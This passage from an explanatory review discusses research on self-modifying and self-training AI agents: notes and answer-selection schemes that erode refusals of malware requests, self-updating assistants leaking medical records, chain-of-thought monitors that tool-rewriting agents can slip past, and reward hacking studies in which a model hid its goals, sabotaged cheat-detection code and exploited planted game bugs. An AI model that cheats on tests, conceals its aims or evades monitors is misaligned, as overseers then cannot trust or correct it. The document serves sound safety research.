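An agent's own record of harmless work can also weaken its refusals. SE-Agent (a coding system unrelated to SEAgent) repairs software, summarises the strategies that worked and reads these notes before later tasks. Shao and colleagues ran it with Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large instruction-tuned model, for three rounds on 50 real software issues. With the notes, the model's refusal rate for the malicious software requests in RedCode-Gen fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the rate at which the requests succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

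This drop is larger than any in the table above, and the model had previously refused almost everything. But the model's weights, the numbers that training changes, stayed the same, so deleting the notes would restore its original behaviour. The result is therefore not evidence of what training does to a model. The notes may have reduced refusals by making every request look like another coding job. Adding a reminder that they were only for reference raised refusals to 66.9% without reducing the number of software issues the agent solved.

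Even a change in how an agent combines its answers can make it refuse fewer harmful requests. The AFlow system searched for the best way to organise several calls to one model on programming problems. The resulting method generated three answers and chose one of them. The refusal rate for malware requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, because the last step tended to choose the most detailed answer, and a refusal contains little detail.

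### Would the failure have happened anyway?

*SEABENCH* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an agent's changes to itself cause its later failures. The agents are personal assistants to a fictional user, with 89 files of emails, calendars, health records and other data. During five ordinary tasks, an agent may rewrite one part of its set-up (its standing instructions, memory procedures or tools). It then stops updating and attempts five more tasks, each of which it could complete safely. A second agent that uses the same model but never updates itself attempts the same tasks.

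Some of the updates worked well in one situation but caused harm in another. For example, one agent wrote a tool that hid sensitive details only if the user turned that option on, when it should have hidden them by default.

Das and colleagues chose the 720 final tests to produce a contrast between the updated agents and their twins. They began with tasks that the twin had completed safely, then had software reword each one up to five times, looking for a version on which only the updated agent failed. The updated agents failed on safety in 316 of the tests (44%) and their twins in none, but this selection makes the contrast much less striking than it seems.

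A fairer comparison includes every version tried. The updated agents failed in 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32%) and the twins in 833 (24%). Only the updated agent failed in 514 cases, and only the twin in 242, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. Still, the twins, which had never changed themselves, failed about three quarters as often as the updated agents. The gap might be smaller in ordinary use, where nobody rewords requests to bring it out.

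Das and colleagues also had a language model judge whether each failure in the final tests could be traced to an earlier update. They acknowledge that their design cannot confirm which update was responsible, because that would require comparing two agents that differ only in that update. It would also be useful to test an assistant whose instructions a person had rewritten after the same five tasks. A hurried office manager might also write "always include all the details", and the assistant might then disclose the same medical record.

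The updated agents also completed more tasks across the final tests, 47.2% compared with 35.7% for their twins. Das and colleagues found that they could often catch failures by monitoring an agent's written reasoning. In a test with one model, their monitor stopped 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It worked worst for agents that had rewritten their tools, catching 55% of their harmful outputs. Such an agent can write harmless reasoning and then run a tool with a dangerous default.

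### What models write about their own values

*When LLMs Modify Themselves* (Stroganov, 2026) reports a more reassuring result. Stroganov let six models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Grok-4, rewrite their own system prompts, the standing instructions that a model reads before each conversation. Each model began with an empty prompt, drafted a new one, tried it in test conversations and either adopted it or stopped. In a third of the 54 runs, the models had no assigned goal. In the rest, they were asked to make themselves happier or better, and they decided what that meant.

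No model wrote itself a goal of deceiving, manipulating or gaining power. Stroganov searched the 134 prompts from the 18 runs without a goal and found no words related to domination or deception. Words for harm appeared in three of those runs, always in instructions to avoid harm. Clarity, curiosity and honesty appeared as values in most of each model's runs.

Stroganov acknowledges that he measured what the prompts stated, not how the models behaved. One GPT-4o run produced 101 versions of its prompt and kept the same core values throughout. A judge compared answers from before and after each of 20 changes by GPT-4o, and could not reliably tell which were better for any of them. A prompt that praises honesty may therefore have little effect on what a model does. In 22 of the 54 runs, the prompt also lost terms for honesty, helpfulness, safety or uncertainty at some point that an earlier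 version had contained.

The set-up also gave the models little reason to adopt a bad aim, since nothing rewarded them for finishing tasks and no training took place. Shao and colleagues' customer-service agent went wrong because a bad action earned a high rating, whereas Stroganov's models received no ratings from anyone else. His results are some evidence against the idea that models drift towards harmful goals whenever they are free to change themselves, but they provide little evidence about what happens when models practise for a reward.

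### When the solver learns to cheat

Rewarded practice could change a model's aims more directly if the model learns to cheat. R-Zero's proposer can earn its reward by asking ambiguous questions, and a solver can cheat too, for instance by making a test pass without fixing the program. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic studied what else a model learns when cheating earns reward.

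Researchers told a base model about several ways to cheat on programming tasks, either in extra training documents or in its prompt. One way was to end a program early with a signal that made the tests appear to have passed. They then trained the model by reinforcement learning on tasks from Anthropic's own training that had those loopholes.

The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in ways that earned no reward. In about half of its replies to simple questions about its goals, it reasoned about hiding its true goals behind a friendly answer. When asked to work on code for detecting this kind of cheating, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. Nobody had asked for the sabotage, so it can't be explained as the model forgetting to refuse. Standard safety training on chat-like prompts made the model behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved when working as an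 agent.

Three remedies worked: preventing the cheating, making the safety training more varied, and inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that cheating is acceptable in this setting. With inoculation prompting, the model cheated in more than 99% of cases, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%. A likely explanation is that a model learns to be the kind of system that breaks rules when it cheats against instructions, but not when it cheats with permission.

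The model did not set its own tasks in this study, and the researchers made sure it had information on how to cheat. The study therefore shows what can happen once a model learns to cheat, but not how often models learn to cheat from self-set practice.

### Cheating on hard tasks

Difficulty seems to affect how often models cheat. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) gave finished models text games and access to a set of files. They hid the solution in one file and planted a bug in the game's code, so that a program could detect cheating without interpreting the model's reasoning. In Wordle, where players guess a five-letter word, the bug completed any guess that was too short with letters from the answer.

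Three games were made harder in five steps, for example by cutting the number of guesses in Wordle from six to two. Five models played each version ten times. Cheating increased with difficulty for most models and games. In one Wordle game with two guesses, a model read the code, noticed a bug and called it a "cheat mechanism" before planning to use it. Forbidding hacks reduced cheating but did not eliminate it.

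Some of this behaviour is ambiguous. In the standard version, the instructions gave the models tools for reading files and did not forbid them to look around. Roth and colleagues concede that a model might open a file out of curiosity. Some models, however, exploited the bug after acknowledging the rules, which is harder to excuse.

Roth and colleagues also had three models play ten games of Wordle in a row, with memory of the earlier games. Once a model had cheated, it almost always cheated again, a habit they call "addictive". This may simply be because a model that has found the file with the answer has its location in memory, and because the runs that include one cheat are those in which the model was already most likely to cheat. The models' weights did not change during these games, so the result does not show that training would strengthen the habit.

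If models cheat more on hard tasks, a self-set curriculum at the edge of their ability would give them more chances to cheat. These findings suggest this risk, but none of the studies tested it.

Group relative policy optimization would also reinforce a cheat more strongly on a hard task. Suppose that one attempt in a group of eight cheats successfully:

| Honest attempts that succeed, out of seven | Advantage of the cheating attempt |
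|---|---|
| 7 | 0 |
| 6 | +0.38 |
| 1 | +1.73 |
| 0 | +2.65 |

When every honest attempt at a task fails, training strongly reinforces a cheat that succeeds. Absolute Zero's formula would also give the proposer its highest reward for such a task, which would push it to write more tasks with the same loophole.

Two things could limit this cheating. Once a cheat works on every attempt, the proposer no longer gets any reward for the task, although by then the solver has learned the habit. Cheating also requires a loophole. Absolute Zero's solver has few opportunities to cheat because it submits an answer that Python checks separately. An agent that can read its tests, explore files or help write the verifier has many more.

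Researchers could test the inference by training two copies of the same model, one on an easy curriculum and one on a hard curriculum, with the same detectable loopholes planted in both. They could then compare how often the two copies cheat on new tasks of equal difficulty. A third copy, trained on hard tasks that people chose, would show whether any increase in cheating comes from the difficulty alone or from letting the model set its own practice.
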